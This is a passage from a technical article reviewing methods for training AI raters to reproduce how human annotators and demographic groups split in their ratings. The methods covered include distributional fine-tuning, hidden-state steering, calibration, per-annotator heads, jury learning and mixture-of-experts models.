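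A developer can train a rater to predict the distribution of human ratings without computing that distribution first. The average cross-entropy over five separate ratings equals the cross-entropy against the share of people who chose each rating, so training on one person's rating at a time gives the same result. But the loss depends only on how many people chose each rating, not on who they were.

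### Fine-tuning a judge on distributions

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, fine-tuned LLM judges with a loss that has two parts. (The conference version is titled *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025).) The main part is the KL divergence from the human distribution, and the other is ordinary cross-entropy against the majority label:

$$L = \alpha \,\text{KL}(q' \,\|\, p) + (1 - \alpha)\,(-\log p_{\text{majority}})$$

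The weight *α* was 0.8 in the version that worked best, and *q′* is a slightly altered copy of the human distribution.

The researchers included the majority label to make training more stable, but it also pulls the prediction away from the human shares. Without the alteration, the loss for the five raters would be lowest when the model gives a rating of 2 a probability of 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100% = 68%, instead of the human share of 60%. The majority-label term helped a little or made no difference. Removing it raised the KL divergence of a Llama model from 0.26 to 0.33 on one dataset, while a Qwen model stayed at 0.23.

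The altered copy is meant to deal with small panels. Another five people might have split differently, so a model that fits the recorded shares exactly is partly fitting chance. At each training step, the software finds a distribution that is close to the recorded one but as far as possible from the model's current prediction, and trains the model on that. The square root of the summed squared differences between the altered and recorded shares can be at most 0.25. If a 60/40 split stays between the same two ratings, it can shift to about 42/58 or 78/22. This seems a sensible amount of doubt, since it is slightly less than the effect of one of the five people changing their answer.

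To find the altered distribution, the software takes five small steps in the direction that increases the KL divergence. After each step, it moves the result back to the nearest valid distribution within the limit. When the model assigns too much probability to the majority rating, the target moves towards the minority rating.

Chen and colleagues compared the method with the untrained model and with training on majority labels alone. These are the KL divergences for Qwen2.5, which has 7 billion parameters:

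| Dataset | No training | Majority labels | Distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 2.08 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| MNLI (the same task with more varied texts) | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| SummEval (quality of news summaries, 1 to 5) | 4.94 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| MT-Bench (which chatbot answer is better?) | 3.36 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

The two trained versions chose the most common human label about equally often, differing by less than one percentage point on every dataset. A developer who checked only agreement with the majority label would have seen almost no benefit from training on distributions.

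The untrained model's large values look worse than they are, because a few near-zero probabilities can produce them. The gain between the two trained versions is more informative. It was large on SNLI and MNLI, where five people had labeled each item, and smaller on MT-Bench, where some items had only one human judgment. With a single judgment, the distribution is just that person's label, so the KL term adds nothing. Training on MT-Bench distributions without altering the targets gave 0.831, almost the same as the 0.833 for majority labels, so the improvement to 0.68 came entirely from altering the targets.

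The SummEval result may also be less meaningful than it appears. Chen and colleagues describe the dataset as rated by both experts and crowd workers. Lyu and colleagues later found that in 807 of the 1,600 records, all five crowd ratings were copies of one another. The crowd's average ratings were also almost uncorrelated with the experts'. If Chen and colleagues included the crowd ratings in their targets, their model partly learned to reproduce faulty data.

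Li and colleagues predict how a population would split between two responses. They use supervised fine-tuning when the data give the size of the split, and have also developed a reinforcement learning method.

### Correcting a single layer

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which a developer may want to avoid, for example because the same model also does other jobs. Lyu and colleagues' method, Human-Residual Steering, keeps every weight fixed and learns a small correction to the model's internal calculations.

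A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of thousands of numbers called a hidden state. The method changes the hidden state after one layer, at the end of the prompt, and the remaining layers then turn the changed version into rating probabilities:

$$h'(x) = h(x) + \alpha V a(x)$$

Here *h(x)* is the original hidden state for item *x*. *V* contains a few directions, usually eight, in which the state can move, and *a(x)* sets how far it moves along each one. A linear formula calculates *a(x)* from the hidden state and the model's original rating logits. The researchers use separate data to choose *α*, which scales the whole correction.

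They first checked whether such corrections could work. For each item, they used the human ratings to find a small change to the hidden state that would produce the right distribution. With Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the average Jensen-Shannon distance between the predicted and human distributions from 0.565 to 0.179 (the maximum on their version of this measure is about 0.83). When they restricted the changes to eight directions, the distance rose only to 0.241.

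That can't yet be used as a rater, because it needs the human ratings it is supposed to predict. As Lyu and colleagues acknowledge, it is not very surprising that changing thousands of numbers can produce any desired values for three to six rating probabilities. It is harder to calculate the right change for an item that nobody has rated.

They trained *V* and the formula for *a(x)* on individual human ratings. The loss was the RPS for ordered scales and cross-entropy for unordered categories, plus a small penalty on large corrections. They tested the result on 14 benchmarks, with tasks such as rating summaries, judging how helpful an answer is, and deciding who is in the wrong in a personal dispute.

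Human-Residual Steering reduced the average distance from 0.565 to 0.352. The best calibration method, which adjusts only the output probabilities, reduced it to 0.377 and did worse than Human-Residual Steering on 13 of the 14 benchmarks. Results were similar for Llama and Gemma models. The mean correlation between the corrected ratings and average human scores also rose from 0.449 to 0.579, although the researchers hadn't trained for this.

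Fine-tuning did somewhat better still, at 0.338. The fine-tuning method was the researchers' own reconstruction of Chen and colleagues' method. It trained 10.1 million numbers, in small matrices added to every layer, rather than all of the model's weights. Human-Residual Steering trained at most 115,000 numbers.

The smaller size does not always make training faster. On one large dataset, Human-Residual Steering took about 189 minutes to train, including the search for starting directions, while fine-tuning took 210 to 240. On another, Human-Residual Steering took 238 minutes and fine-tuning took 111. The search may be unnecessary, since random starting directions worked equally well in a test on one benchmark.

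The RPS worked well as a loss for ordered scales. Replacing it with cross-entropy made the Jensen-Shannon distance worse in 39 of 42 comparisons across four models. But when Lyu and colleagues scored their main model with the RPS itself, training with the RPS had an average advantage of only 0.002, so the benefit depends a lot on the measure.

Corrections learned on one task don't transfer well to another. On seven benchmarks with five-point scales, the average RPS was 1.096 without correction, 0.473 with a correction trained on the same benchmark, and 0.850 with one trained on a different benchmark. Calibration transferred better, with an average RPS of 0.732. A developer would therefore need human ratings for each quality they want the rater to judge. They would also need access to the model's internal states, which companies that sell models over the internet generally don't provide.

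### Calibration alone

Calibration leaves the model unchanged and learns a formula that converts its output probabilities into better ones. The best calibration method achieved 83% of the improvement that fine-tuning did, measured from the original distance of 0.565.

The simplest version is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number, *T*. If a model gives 90% to a rating of 2 and 10% to a rating of 4, setting *T* to 2 changes this to 75% and 25%, and setting it to about 5.4 gives 60% and 40%. But the same *T* applies to every item, so it also flattens predictions for items on which people agree, and it can't change which rating is most likely.

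Developers usually choose *T* by checking the model's confidence against majority labels, but a confidence that is right for predicting the majority label can be too high for predicting individual ratings. Suppose people always split 60/40 and the model identifies the majority label 90% of the time. Its confidence should be 0.9 for predicting the majority label but 0.58 for predicting individual ratings, because on average only 58% of people agree with the label it picks (0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40%).

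Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured the cost of this mistake with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted and human shares:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

Predicting 2 with certainty for the five raters gives a squared error of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. Dogah compared temperatures fitted to majority labels with temperatures fitted to human distributions, using images with about 51 annotators each and sentence pairs with 100 each. Fitting to majority labels was worse in all nine tests, by 0.002 to 0.134. The difference was tiny for images, where people mostly agreed, and much larger for sentence pairs. The largest differences came from a set of sentence pairs on which the models were right only 50% to 53% of the time, so the differences of 0.045 to 0.053 on the other set are probably a better guide. All the models were far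 smaller than a typical LLM rater.

A more flexible formula can also move probability from one rating to another, which matters when a model uses the scale differently from people. In one translation task, *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) found that LLM judges mostly gave very high ratings, unlike the human judges. It corrected this with a linear formula that converts the model's ratings into human ones. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) likewise uses human ratings to adjust a judge's probabilities, and recommends this when fine-tuning is impractical or impossible.

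Bisharat and colleagues tested how much each kind of adjustment contributes. They trained a small language model on the majority labels of their 9,553 Instagram comments, then improved it in steps. Their flexible formula was

$$p' = \text{softmax}(W \log p + b)$$

where softmax is the usual conversion from logits to probabilities. With three severity levels, *W* has nine numbers and *b* has three, so there are only 12 numbers to learn. They also repeated the main steps on two other datasets, one of irony judgments and one of abuse ratings on a five-level scale:

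| Step | Brier score, Instagram | Gap closed, Instagram | Gap closed, irony | Gap closed, abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | 50% | 63% | 27% |
| Flexible formula fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% | – | – |
| Flexible formula fitted to distributions | 0.144 | 67% | 63% | 22% |
| Trained on distributions, then calibrated | 0.137 | 70% | 67% | 32% |
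| Noise floor | 0.069 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The "gap" is the distance between the starting score and the noise floor, the error that even a perfect predictor would show. For *n* ratings, the researchers estimate the floor as

$$\frac{1 - \sum_k q_k^2}{n}$$

For a 60/40 split among five people, this is (1 − 0.52) / 5 = 0.096, and for a unanimous comment it is 0. The average over all comments was 0.069, which is probably too low because five people tend to look more unanimous than the population they come from. The usual correction, dividing by *n* − 1, would raise the floor to about 0.086, but a model that sees only the text may never reach it. The percentages are therefore rough, but the order of the steps doesn't depend on them.

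The model had been far too confident, and correcting this closed half of the gap on Instagram without any information about disagreement. Fitting the flexible formula to distributions instead of majority labels improved the score by another 0.020. Training the model on distributions improved it by only 0.007 more, but this gain appeared in each of five repetitions with different random seeds. Without calibration, the model trained on distributions scored 0.155, which is worse than the calibrated model trained only on majority labels.

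The researchers also tested how much of the benefit came from lower confidence alone. They trained a model on artificial distributions that put most of the probability on the majority label and some on neighboring levels, regardless of how the votes were actually split. It scored 0.167, not far from the 0.155 for training on the real votes. After calibration, it scored 0.143.

Only part of this held on the other two datasets, which cover irony and abuse. Temperature scaling accounted for most of the improvement on both, and training on distributions again added a little. The flexible formula didn't help further on irony and did slightly worse than temperature scaling on abuse. Even the best result on abuse closed only about a third of the gap, so calibration was far from enough there.

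In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a more flexible formula like the one above did much better than temperature scaling (0.377 compared with 0.476, where lower is better). This is probably because their judges had never been trained on the tasks and used the scales differently from people, while Bisharat and colleagues' model had already learned from human labels and was mainly overconfident. Calibration also helped language models that hadn't been trained on the task to rate the Instagram comments, reducing the Brier score of a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters from 0.342 to 0.149.

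Calibration needs little information about each item. Fitting the formula to one randomly chosen rating per comment worked as well as fitting it to all five, with a score of 0.146 in both cases. The formula has only 12 numbers to fit, and they are estimated from thousands of comments together. Across that many comments, single ratings still show how often people give each answer.

Calibration can improve a model's average score even if the model still predicts poorly which comments people will disagree about. In Bisharat and colleagues' data, the model's uncertainty barely correlated with the annotators' disagreement, at 0.117 before calibration and 0.143 after it. Using that uncertainty to pick out contested comments worked little better than guessing. A simple table that gave each comment the average distribution for its predicted level ("mild" or one of two others) scored 0.154, close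 to the flexible formula's 0.144. Much of the improvement therefore comes from learning how people typically split, and less from predicting how they will split over a particular comment.

### Why the gap between men and women did not close

The Instagram data don't record who gave each rating, so Bisharat and colleagues used the irony dataset to compare groups. Men called 32.3% of the items ironic and women 30.4%, but the majority of men and the majority of women gave opposite answers on 26% of items. Some of these disagreements probably happened by chance, especially where only a few people of each gender had rated an item.

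The researchers compared each model's predictions with the two group distributions separately. These are the Brier scores:

| Model | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.283 | 0.318 |
| Trained on majority labels, then calibrated | 0.212 | 0.249 |
| Trained to preserve the distribution | 0.205 | 0.244 |

Both men and women benefited, mostly from calibration. Training on distributions added a small but statistically significant gain of 0.007 for men and 0.005 for women. The gap between the two groups didn't close. It was 0.037 for the calibrated model and 0.038 for the model trained on distributions (calculated before rounding), which was not a significant difference.

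Bisharat and colleagues attribute this to the limit described earlier, that one distribution can't match two groups that disagree. Suppose 20% of men and 60% of women call one comment ironic, and the figures are reversed for another comment. If equal numbers of men and women rated them, the pooled share is 40% for both comments, which doesn't show which group was more likely to call each one ironic. A model that predicts the pooled share perfectly is wrong by 20 percentage points for each group on each comment.

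In this example, however, the errors for men and women are equal, even though the model misses the disagreement completely. So using one distribution explains why the model can't match both groups, but doesn't by itself explain why the match is worse for women. The model's predictions may be closer to men's judgments on average, or women's ratings may have a higher noise floor.

The second possibility could matter a lot. If a group is evenly split, the formula for the noise floor gives 0.125 with four ratings per item and 0.167 with three. One missing rater would create a difference of 0.042, larger than the gap in the experiment. Bisharat and colleagues acknowledge that sparser or more varied ratings could explain part of the gap, and recommend comparing each group's error with its own noise floor. They also note that they tested only two groups, on a task where mistakes do little harm.

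Closing the gap in average error between groups would still not show where they disagree. To show that 60% of women and 20% of men consider a comment ironic, a rater has to make a different prediction for each group, so it needs some information about whose judgment it is predicting.

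## How can one model keep different raters and groups apart?

A single model can distinguish between people or groups if it processes every text the same way but has some separate parts for each person or group. The simplest design gives every annotator their own output. Later designs give the model a description of the annotator, and one from November 2026 also takes into account which group a text is about. Models with this information usually predict individual ratings better than models without it. Most of the models tested so far are small text classifiers, so it is less certain how well these designs would work in a large language model that follows a written prompt.

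### One output per annotator

One way to model 18 annotators is to train a separate model on each person's labels, but each model then learns only from the texts that its annotator labeled. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) compared this with a design in which annotators share most of one model.

In the shared design, a network called an encoder turns a text into a list of 768 numbers. The same list goes to 18 "heads", which are small output layers with their own weights. Each head predicts the label that one annotator would give.

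Most annotators never see most texts, so training counts errors only where a label exists. If annotators 3, 7 and 12 labeled a post, training adjusts their three heads and the shared encoder but does not change the other 15 heads. Annotator 5's head still benefits because it uses the same encoder.

The researchers used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. About three of the 18 annotators labeled each post as hate speech or not. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flags (100 is perfect). The models with several outputs predicted the majority label by taking a majority vote of their outputs.

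| Model | F1, majority label | F1, individual labels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 57.3 | – | 21 minutes |
| 18 separate models | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158 minutes |
| Shared encoder with 18 heads | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22 minutes |

A model can predict the majority label better without training on it. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest this is because majority labels are inconsistent. Three people may call a post hateful because of a certain phrase, while three others don't object to the same phrase in another post. Each person's labels may be more consistent.

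The 63.2 doesn't prove that the heads learned what distinguishes the annotators, because the table doesn't show how well the model trained on majority labels would have predicted individual labels. There is some indirect evidence that they did. The heads' predictions varied most on posts that annotators disagreed about, and this variation tracked disagreement better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty did. But a model trained to predict the amount of disagreement directly, with no separate heads, tracked it about as well. A developer who only wants to find contested posts may not need heads, but would still need something like them to predict who objects.

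Heads work badly for annotators with few labels. On a second dataset, in which 82 people had marked emotions in Reddit posts, the multi-head model beat the majority-label model on only two of six emotions. Twenty-nine of them had labeled fewer than 1,000 training posts, and the emotions were rare. Annotators marked fear in about 1.6% of posts on average, so 1,000 labels would include about 16 examples of it. Some heads had no positive examples. When the researchers kept only the 53 people with more than 1,000 labels, the multi-head model did better on four of the six emotions, although the two models' results still overlapped a lot.

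Some datasets have thousands of annotators, and a head for each would take a lot of computation and be poorly trained. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggested giving heads to clusters of like-minded annotators. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Majority Voting*, using only anonymous annotator numbers. Their software measures how much more often than chance each pair of annotators agrees on the items both have labeled. It groups annotators who agree, takes a majority vote within each cluster, and trains the model on the clusters' labels. In a Nigerian Pidgin dataset, 11 annotators formed clusters of three, three and five.

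Belay and colleagues found that clustering annotators improved accuracy over both majority labels and individual annotator models across 40 datasets in 18 languages. But they measured accuracy against the overall majority label, so the improvement doesn't show that their models represent minority views any better. Taking a vote within a cluster can also hide disagreement among its members.

### Jury learning

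Separate heads don't use what a developer may know about the annotators. If two women of the same age have similar tastes, the model has to learn those tastes from each woman's labels separately. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) borrows a solution from recommender systems, which predict what someone will think of a film partly from the opinions of similar people.

Their model represents the comment, the annotator and the annotator's groups as embeddings, which are lists of numbers adjusted during training. An encoder produces the comment's embedding, while the model stores one embedding for each annotator and one for each group, such as women or conservatives. The model joins these embeddings end to end and passes them through a network. Part of the network multiplies features together so that it can respond to combinations, such as a certain kind of comment and a certain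 kind of person. The network outputs the toxicity rating, from 0 to 4, that it predicts this annotator would give. To predict someone else's rating of the same comment, the model uses that person's annotator and group embeddings instead.

Gordon and colleagues trained the model on 107,620 social media comments with five ratings each, from about 17,000 people. Most of them rated only about 20 comments, far too few to train a separate head for each person. The group embeddings let the model learn from everyone in a group, and the annotator embedding records how one member differs from the rest.

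The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.61 points on comments it hadn't been trained on. A standard classifier, which makes one prediction for everyone, was off by 0.90. A version given people's groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so group membership alone provided only about a third of the improvement. The full model's errors were also more even across groups. The standard classifier's error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, while the full model's was 0.65 and 0.62. These results don't measure how well such models predict the ratings of people who weren't in the training data.

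The "jury" comes in after training. A developer describes who should fill each of 12 seats, for instance six women and six men, or more specifically a Black woman who identifies as LGBTQ+. The software then:

1. picks annotators at random who fit the descriptions;
2. predicts each one's rating of the comment and averages the 12 predictions;
3. repeats this with 100 different juries and takes the median of their averages.

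Using the median keeps a few unusual juries from deciding the result. The software also shows how often juries with the same composition disagree, and can find the smallest change in composition that would reverse the verdict. A developer can vary the jury's composition by topic, for example by adding women when a comment is about women's issues.

Gordon and colleagues tested the predicted verdicts on 550 comments that ten people had rated. The average of the model's ten predictions differed from the real average by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier.

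They also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and analyzed 16 of the results. The annotators behind the training data were 74% White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the proportion of non-White members, or about three quarters, and 31.5 times the proportion of non-binary members. On average, these juries changed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions on whether a comment was toxic. The changes mostly affected divisive comments. Two random annotators disagreed 46% of the time about comments whose classification changed, and 37% of the time about the rest.

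Some of those changes probably came from the new model rather than the moderators' choices. The comparison changed both the model and the makeup of the panel, and the jury model predicted even the ratings of ordinary panels from the dataset more accurately than the standard classifier did. A jury with the dataset's original mix of people would therefore have changed some decisions too. Comparing the moderators' juries with that one would show how much their choices mattered.

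### DEM-MoE: different experts for different people

Jury learning uses the same network for every annotator. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* introduced DEM-MoE, a model that can use different parts of its network for different annotators. MoE stands for "mixture of experts", a design in which a model contains several small networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each input.

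As in jury learning, the input *x* joins an embedding of the text to embeddings of the annotator and their demographic attributes. The annotator and demographic embeddings aren't fixed lists of numbers. Each is a bell curve with a learned center and width, and training draws samples from it. The joined input then goes to a gate, a small layer that gives every expert a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

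$$p = \text{softmax}(W_s x + b)$$

The gate keeps the two or three experts with the highest probabilities, depending on the dataset. Each of them processes the whole input, and the model adds up their outputs, weighted by the probabilities:

$$h = \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} p_j\, f_j(x)$$

Here *f<sub>j</sub>(x)* is the output of expert *j*, and a final layer turns *h* into a predicted rating. The gate has to learn which experts suit which combinations of text and person, because nobody assigns experts to groups such as older people or women.

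A gate trained only to predict ratings tends to send nearly everything to a few experts, which leaves the others with little to learn from. The training loss therefore adds several terms to the squared error of the predicted rating:

| Added term | Intended effect |
|---|---|
| Two embedding terms | Keep the annotator and demographic embeddings close to a standard bell curve, which limits memorization |
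| Load | Prevents experts from going mostly unused, while allowing some to be more popular than others |
| Orthogonality | Makes the experts produce different outputs for the same input |
| Variance | Makes the gate's scores depend more on the input |
| Demographic specialization | Encourages groups within one attribute, such as men and women, to use different experts |

The researchers apply the load, orthogonality and variance terms lightly at first so that the gate tries several experts, then more heavily so that the experts specialize.

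They compared DEM-MoE with five alternatives, including their own version of jury learning and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on texts with descriptions of the annotators. They averaged the errors in predicting individual ratings separately for each demographic attribute, such as age or race. No text appeared in both the training and test sets, but many annotators did:

| Dataset | Texts | Annotators | Overlap of annotators | DEM-MoE's result |
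|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 107,620 | 17,172 | 40% | Best on every attribute |
| Offensiveness of comments | 1,500 | 262 | 92% | Best on every attribute except race |
| Doctors' communication with patients | 2,230 | 589 | 87% | Best on every attribute, tied on gender |
| Politeness of emails | 3,718 | 506 | 91% | Tied for best on gender and education |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-350) | 350 | 123 | 85% | Behind the fine-tuned Llama |

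The high overlap means that, outside the toxicity dataset, DEM-MoE mostly predicted new ratings by raters who were in its training data. It gives raters who weren't the same default annotator embedding, so only their demographics distinguish them.

DEM-MoE did well where people disagreed a lot and demographics helped predict how. In DICES, demographics predict ratings only weakly, so the gate has little information for choosing between experts. Two of the experts handled most of the ratings there, regardless of the annotator's group. The Llama model presumably did better on DICES because understanding the conversation mattered more than knowing who was rating it. This is discouraging for using such a design for safety ratings, since DICES is the only one of the five datasets about the safety of AI output.

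Llama's errors on DICES were over a third larger with only the text and no fine-tuning than they were after fine-tuning. Much of this improvement probably came from learning how people use the rating scale, so it doesn't show that the descriptions of annotators helped.

DEM-MoE's advantage over jury learning, the method most similar to it, may not come entirely from its design. Jury learning did much worse than DEM-MoE on the toxicity comments, even though Gordon and colleagues had developed it on that dataset. The researchers' version of jury learning used a different text encoder from the original, which may have contributed. Size could also explain some of the gap. The researchers argue that DEM-MoE doesn't win merely by being larger, since it trains 2.5 million parameters and the fine-tuned Llama trains 3.4 million. This is a fair point about Llama, but their version of jury learning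 trained only 0.5 million.

On politeness, where race was the strongest demographic predictor of ratings, the model used clearly different experts for raters of different races. The training loss directly encourages this, so some separation was to be expected. Lower prediction error is better evidence that the separation is useful. The model also has no explicit representation of intersectional groups. It receives "Black" and "woman" as separate attributes and has to learn from the data whether the combination matters.

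### Filling sparse groups with generated ratings

Some combinations of attributes have few real ratings, or none for a given text. The DEM-MoE paper tried to fill these gaps by generating ratings with demographic prompting and training on them.

They first checked the generated ratings against real ones. The best of four models overall was a Llama with 70 billion parameters. Here is its average error next to that of a trivial method, which gives every text the dataset's mean rating:

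| Dataset | Llama 70B | Always the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Politeness | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Chatbot safety (scale of 1 to 3) | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Doctors' communication | 1.02 | 0.87 |
| Toxicity | 0.93 | 1.05 |

The researchers describe the agreement with people as moderate, but on politeness and doctors' communication, the generated ratings were further from people's ratings than a constant rating would have been. They still correlated with people's ratings, at 0.50 on politeness and 0.23 on doctors' communication.

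The researchers then varied how many generated ratings they added and how they used them. They tried training on generated ratings first and real ones afterwards, mixing the two equally, and mixing them with weights. The weight of a generated rating was

$$w = A \cdot \frac{1}{T} \cdot \frac{1}{P}$$

where *A* is higher if the language model had matched real ratings by the persona's demographic groups, *T* reflects its error on a cluster of similar people, and *P* is how common that cluster is. Halving *P* doubles the weight, so rare groups count for more. These are also the groups with the fewest real ratings for checking whether the generated ones are any good.

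No method worked on every task. Mixing in generated ratings helped most on offensiveness and chatbot safety. It helped little on politeness and not at all on doctors' communication, where a rating may depend on someone's own experience of illness and medical care. Adding ratings from randomly chosen personas helped more than adding ratings from personas chosen to increase the diversity of views.

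The main danger of training on generated ratings is that stereotypes are treated as real observations. Occhipinti and colleagues found that language models told to answer as a woman exaggerated how offensive women found comments. A rater trained on such answers would learn the exaggeration, and testing it against more generated ratings would not reveal the mistake.

The prompts could make this worse. For offensiveness and toxicity, the DEM-MoE researchers gave the language model a sample answer in which an imaginary annotator says a comment targets their own demographic group and rates it 5 out of 5. This may lead the model to rate comments as offensive or toxic more often than the group's members would. The prompt about doctors included an instruction to use the whole scale over many ratings, so some of the variety in the model's answers came from that instruction.

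The researchers acknowledge that group profiles could be stereotyped. They recommend using generated ratings sparingly for personal subjects such as medical care, labeling them clearly, and never using them to replace ratings from a diverse set of real people.

### Who is rating, and whom the text is about

The designs so far don't include the group a text is about (the target group) as an input. This can matter a lot, because someone who is relaxed about insults in general may react differently to insults aimed at their own group. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, built a model that represents both the rater's group and the target group.

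Gupta and colleagues use one head for each rater group and one for each target group, meaning the group a post is about. Four rater groups and four target groups therefore need 8 heads, and 20 of each need 40. A separate head for every pair, such as Asian raters judging posts about Black people, would require 16 heads in the smaller case and 400 in the larger one, and many of them would have almost no data.

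A post goes through a shared encoder, which produces *h(x)*. The model adds an adjustment for the rater's group *a* and another for the target group *t*:

$$z = h(x) + W_a e_a + W_t e_t$$

where *e<sub>a</sub>* and *e<sub>t</sub>* are the groups' embeddings, and the matrices *W<sub>a</sub>* and *W<sub>t</sub>* convert them to the right size. The head for the rater's group and the head for the target group both read *z*, and the model adds their outputs:

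$$\text{logits} = g_a(z) + g_t(z)$$

It might seem that adding things up leaves no room for interactions, so that Asian raters could be stricter in general but not especially strict about posts targeting Asian people. The design avoids this because each head reads a list that includes both adjustments. If a head simply multiplies *z* by a list of weights *u*, the sum contains the terms

$$u_a \cdot W_t e_t + u_t \cdot W_a e_a$$

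and these depend on the particular pair of groups. The model can therefore learn that a pair is special while still sharing what it learns across pairs. Each training example changes only the shared parts and the parts for its own two groups.

Gupta and colleagues tested two versions on posts from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. One learned from individual ratings, and the other from one merged label per rater group. The first comparison model had the rater's group written into the text, and the second knew only the target group. All of them had to predict how members of the targeted group would rate a post, for instance how Black raters would judge a post about Black people. The researchers averaged the F1 scores across groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also measured recall for each group, which is the share of toxic posts that the model caught, and subtracted the lowest group's recall from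 the highest:

| Model | F1, target known | F1, target detected | Recall gap, target known | Recall gap, target detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater and target groups, individual ratings | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Rater and target groups, merged group labels | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Rater's group written into the text | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Target group only | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

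The "detected" columns show results when software had to predict whom each post was about, as it would on a real platform. Its accuracy ranged from 77% for White targets to 87% for Black ones. These mistakes made every model less accurate but didn't change how the models ranked. The new design also did best on the toxicity comments that Gordon and colleagues had used.

The recall gap narrowed because recall rose most for the groups where it had been lowest with the other models. Recall was 0.53 for posts about Asian people, up from 0.42 when the rater's group was written into the text, and 0.70 for posts about Black people, up from 0.64. The researchers hadn't trained the model to reduce this gap. The model still missed nearly half of the toxic posts about Asian people.

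The figures for small groups are also less certain than the published margins suggest. The dataset has 621 cases in which an Asian rater judged a post about Asian people, and the test set contains a fifth of the posts, so it has about 124 of these cases. Even if all 124 were toxic, a recall of 0.53 would have a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. The published margin of 0.01 reflects only the variation between five training runs.

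Training on individual ratings worked only slightly better than training on merged group labels. One reason may be that a group often had only one rater per post, which made the merged label the same as the individual rating.

### What it takes to keep people apart

All of these designs need disaggregated ratings, and a head or an embedding for each annotator requires a record of who gave each rating. Jury learning also uses details such as race, political affiliation and whether someone is a parent. Gordon and colleagues warn that attackers might recover private information about jurors, and recommend telling annotators about the risk. The trained model is also sensitive, because it imitates particular people's opinions. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues note that annotators may not want to be linked to their judgments of hate speech.

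Gupta and colleagues' model is less intrusive because it needs each rater's group but not their identity. This probably makes it less accurate about individuals. Removing annotators' identities from jury learning, while keeping their groups, eliminated about two thirds of its improvement over a standard classifier.

Small groups remain a problem in every design. White raters gave 76% of the ratings that Gupta and colleagues used. The researchers left out Middle Eastern, Native American and Pacific Islander people because there were too few examples, so their model makes no predictions for those groups. The jury learning researchers had over 11,000 annotators in their test set but only 54 conservative Hispanic men, and they had to drop about 4% of the moderators' seat descriptions because too few people in the dataset matched them. Sharing an encoder helps a model learn about small groups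 from limited data, but it can make those groups' predicted ratings too similar to everyone else's.

Someone also has to define the groups. If a form offers only "male" and "female", developers can't include a non-binary juror later, and a category such as "Asian" combines people who may have little in common. Developers can avoid naming groups by clustering annotators according to their ratings, as Belay and colleagues did. But they then need more information about a cluster's members to tell whether it represents young women, strict raters of all kinds, or people who misread the instructions.

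## Do trained raters learn about groups or about individuals?

Trained raters seem to learn mostly about individuals. Adding each rater's age, gender, race and education to a language model's training data makes it a little better at predicting the same people's ratings of new texts, but hardly any better at predicting the ratings of people who aren't in that data. A few of someone's past ratings usually predict their next one better than their demographics do. Groups can still differ on average, and those differences may matter even when they barely help to predict any one member's ratings.

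### Known raters and new raters

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tests this question most directly. It combines five published datasets into a collection called DEMO, in which 2,614 people in the US gave 147,297 ratings to 21,632 texts. They judged the intimacy or sentiment of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, or the safety of chatbot conversations (from DICES-350).

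The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to predict the rating that a particular person gave a particular text. The model had a small output layer like a reward model's, so it chose a point on the scale instead of writing an answer. They compared four kinds of input:

- the text alone;
- the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education;
- the text with an ID number for the rater;
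- the text with both the demographics and the ID.

They also divided the data into training and test sets in two ways. The "instance split" separates texts. For offensiveness, the model trained on 1,050 comments and had to predict ratings of 300 others, but the same 262 people had rated both sets. The "annotator split" separates people. There the model trained on 183 people's ratings and had to predict those of 53 others, although most of the comments were the same. (The remaining data in each case served to tune the training.)

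An LLM rater that represents a whole population has to do well on new people, because almost nobody in the population will be in its training data. These are the results compared with training on the text alone, averaged over 30 training runs:

| Added to the text | New texts, known raters | New raters |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | Small gain | Negligible gain |
| ID | Much larger gain | Negligible gain |
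| Both | About the same as the ID alone | Negligible gain |

As expected, IDs don't help with new raters, since a model can't learn anything about rater 72 if rater 72 isn't in the training data. Demographics don't help either, which is more informative. If the model had learned that older women tend to object to a certain kind of joke, this should have helped it with older women it hadn't seen.

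Orlikowski and colleagues repeated the test on known raters with a Mistral model for two of the tasks and found the same pattern. But they tested only four attributes, which didn't include politics or religion.

### When a description works as a name

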